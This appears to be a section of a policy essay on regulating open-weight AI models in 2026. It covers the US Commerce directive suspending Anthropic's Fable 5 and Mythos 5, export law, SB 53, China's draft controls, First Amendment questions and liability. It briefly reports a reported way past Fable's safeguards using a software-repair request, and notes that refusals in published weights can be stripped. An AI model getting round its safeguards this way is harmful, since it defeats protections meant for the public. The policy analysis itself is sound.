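Restricting American open models would have other drawbacks. An article in Just Security warns, as Hedlin does, that users would turn to Chinese models. Another article there says that export controls would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. Both arguments are stronger against a general ban than against a rule for a few very dangerous models.

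The government has since begun a voluntary safety review of new frontier models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that American open-weight models were exempt and that the White House didn't plan to publish the review's framework. If so, the exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because open releases, unlike closed ones, can't be reversed if they have a problem the review would have caught. The exemption may also leave the government without the evidence that the NTIA wanted it to collect.

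### The directive of June 2026

Closed developers had less freedom that summer. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time.

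The letter gave no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the government had learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards. As the company understood it, this involved asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration it saw were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It called this a poor reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people had access to, but said governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

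The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found the method that worried the government. Fable 5 returned gradually, while Mythos 5 was at first cleared only for American organisations.

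The government could not have cut off access to an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The ability to cut off a closed model is an advantage if the danger is real, but a serious disadvantage if the government is mistaken. A hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it for more than two weeks through no fault of its own, while a hospital with its own copy of an open model would have been unaffected.

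#### Is using a model an export?

The directive's legal basis was uncertain. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released." The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering someone's prompt probably isn't a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

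The government might reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but export law doesn't count sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government, and in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) he considered its legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June, a week before the directive ended.

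Sending a model's weights abroad fits the idea of an export well, since whoever receives them has the technology. But the export rules generally don't apply to software that is already widely available. A developer could therefore need a licence to send secret weights to one laboratory abroad, while weights that everyone can download may fall outside the rules. This exception makes sense for a textbook, because there is little point in keeping a published book from one foreign reader, but it makes less sense as a way to decide whether someone should publish a dangerous model in the first place.

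### Disclosure laws in the states

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires transparency from developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the European threshold. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release such a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

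SB 53 has no exemption for open-source models. Its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model, so publishing the weights requires the same report as launching a hosted service. Small open developers are exempt only because their models are small. This seems better than Europe's approach for the most powerful models, since outsiders can't learn from the weights what the developer knew about the risks. But reporting incidents will be easier for closed developers, which can see what happens on their own servers.

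The law might not survive a challenge in court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the amendment, and they describe California as an early test case. Members of Congress have proposed a federal law on disclosing training data, and it could face similar objections.

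### China's support and its draft controls

President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cautions against reading this as unconditional support. Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and China's regulation on generative AI emphasizes development and security equally. Webster concludes that the government hasn't decided how to balance the two.

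China gains a good deal from open models, which spread Chinese technology abroad, attract investors and talent, and put pressure on American companies' prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown on them, because the state already monitors the platforms anyone would need to reach many people. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason. The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so it presumably found their risks acceptable.

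On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

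The Chinese draft seems favourable to open developers, but it simplifies licensing without removing it. If the final rules require a licence before a company publishes a restricted model's weights, officials will be able to refuse it before publication, the only time a refusal can work. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out after the draft, so the proposal hasn't ended large open releases. In June, the US Commerce Department treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export, while the Chinese draft does not regulate such use.

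### Whether weights are speech

American developers might argue that the First Amendment protects their right to publish weights. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, made a similar argument about software in the 1990s when he challenged export controls on encryption code. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled by two to one that the source code was protected speech. The ruling remains influential, although the court later withdrew it to rehear the case.

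Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code, which programmers read to learn each other's ideas. Weights, which can run to several hundred billion numbers, mainly tell a machine what to do, and people don't read them to learn what their author thinks.

The Lawfare essay that distinguished models from systems takes the opposite view. It argues that language models are themselves a form of "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and model it. If so, the government could restrict them only for a compelling reason and with a narrow measure. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, arguing that a chatbot's answers usually aren't a message from any human but that some laws on weights or outputs could still be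 unconstitutional.

Rozenshtein's argument seems strongest when the government is concerned about what a model can do, such as build a working attack on a browser. It would be weaker if officials banned a model for its political opinions. A ban on Chinese models could raise this problem if officials justified it by citing the models' censorship or propaganda.

Even if weights aren't speech, a licensing system might be unlawful. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. But they also think that restricting open releases or API access would be a prior restraint, a restriction that stops expression before it happens, and American courts are very suspicious of those. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system,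 whatever courts eventually decide about weights. In earlier film censorship cases, courts required three safeguards that the June directive did not offer Anthropic: quick decisions, prompt review by a judge, and a requirement that the censor prove the case for a ban.

These protections would make it harder for the government to block a model on a vague suspicion, which benefits even people who think weights are only machinery. They might also be too slow for an emergency, but a developer about to publish can usually wait a few weeks. The constitutional argument for publishing a paper on training methods is much stronger, since a paper plainly communicates ideas. American law may therefore allow tighter limits on weights than on research, which roughly fits the fact that weights can help a criminal more quickly.

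In the introduction to its July amendment, the EU accepts that the new bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to do business, but considers them justified and proportionate. Even if everyone agreed that weights were speech, a European developer would therefore still have to argue that a restriction goes too far.

### Control or foreseeable harm

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source project Drupal, argues in an essay on his website that each party should answer for the decisions it controls (*Responsibility follows control*). A developer controls training, testing and release. A site such as Hugging Face controls how it describes and checks the files it offers. A company that builds a product controls what data and tools the model can use. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this with drink-driving, where the law puts separate duties on carmakers,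 drivers and bars.

Suppose a hospital connects an open model to its patient records and lets it delete files without human approval. If the model deletes the wrong records, most of the blame belongs to the hospital or its contractor, because either could have required that approval. Buytaert's principle fits this case well. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly argues that the firms providing access to models are often in the best position to deal with misuse.

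It works less well for the extortion gang that runs a model on its own computers. The gang is responsible, but the police may never find it, and no host or product builder is involved. The developer had control only until it published the weights. Buytaert accepts that release could be the last moment when anyone can prevent a catastrophe, so he would let governments block a release in rare cases. He wants clear evidence that the answer to two questions is yes:

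1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use?
2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce that danger?

He uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass deaths or something comparable, which leaves out fraud and ordinary abuse. In July 2026 he hadn't seen public evidence that any open-weight model met this standard, though he expected one eventually would. The rise in cyberattacks that Britain reported in November wouldn't meet it either, since good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks.

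Buytaert's test protects developers from weak or politically convenient accusations. But it requires "clear evidence", which is a demanding standard for a decision that nobody can reverse. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model would make it much easier to start a pandemic. That isn't clear evidence, so the test would let the developer publish, although few people would accept a 10% chance of that. A better rule for models near the threshold would let the government delay the release for a fixed period while evaluators investigate.

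If a government blocks the release of a model but a developer in another country will probably publish a similar one within months, the block may only delay the danger. The delay could still help if defenders used the time.

Others would make developers responsible for harm they can foresee. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes bans on open models but argues that all developers should have to reduce significant, foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. This duty would give developers a reason to act before release, when their choices matter most, and could give victims someone to sue when the criminal has disappeared. But a court might treat almost any misuse as foreseeable, since some people will predictably use a good model for fraud. A large company could insure against such claims, while a non-profit such as Ai2 might stop publishing.

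The two approaches overlap more than their supporters' arguments suggest. Both make developers responsible for testing, and neither excuses the criminal. They differ mainly on how to treat a developer that tested its model, found it dangerous, and published it with refusals that a stranger then removed. On a narrow reading of control, the stranger is to blame for what follows. But the developer had full control over its own choice to rely on a safeguard that it knew anyone could remove in minutes.
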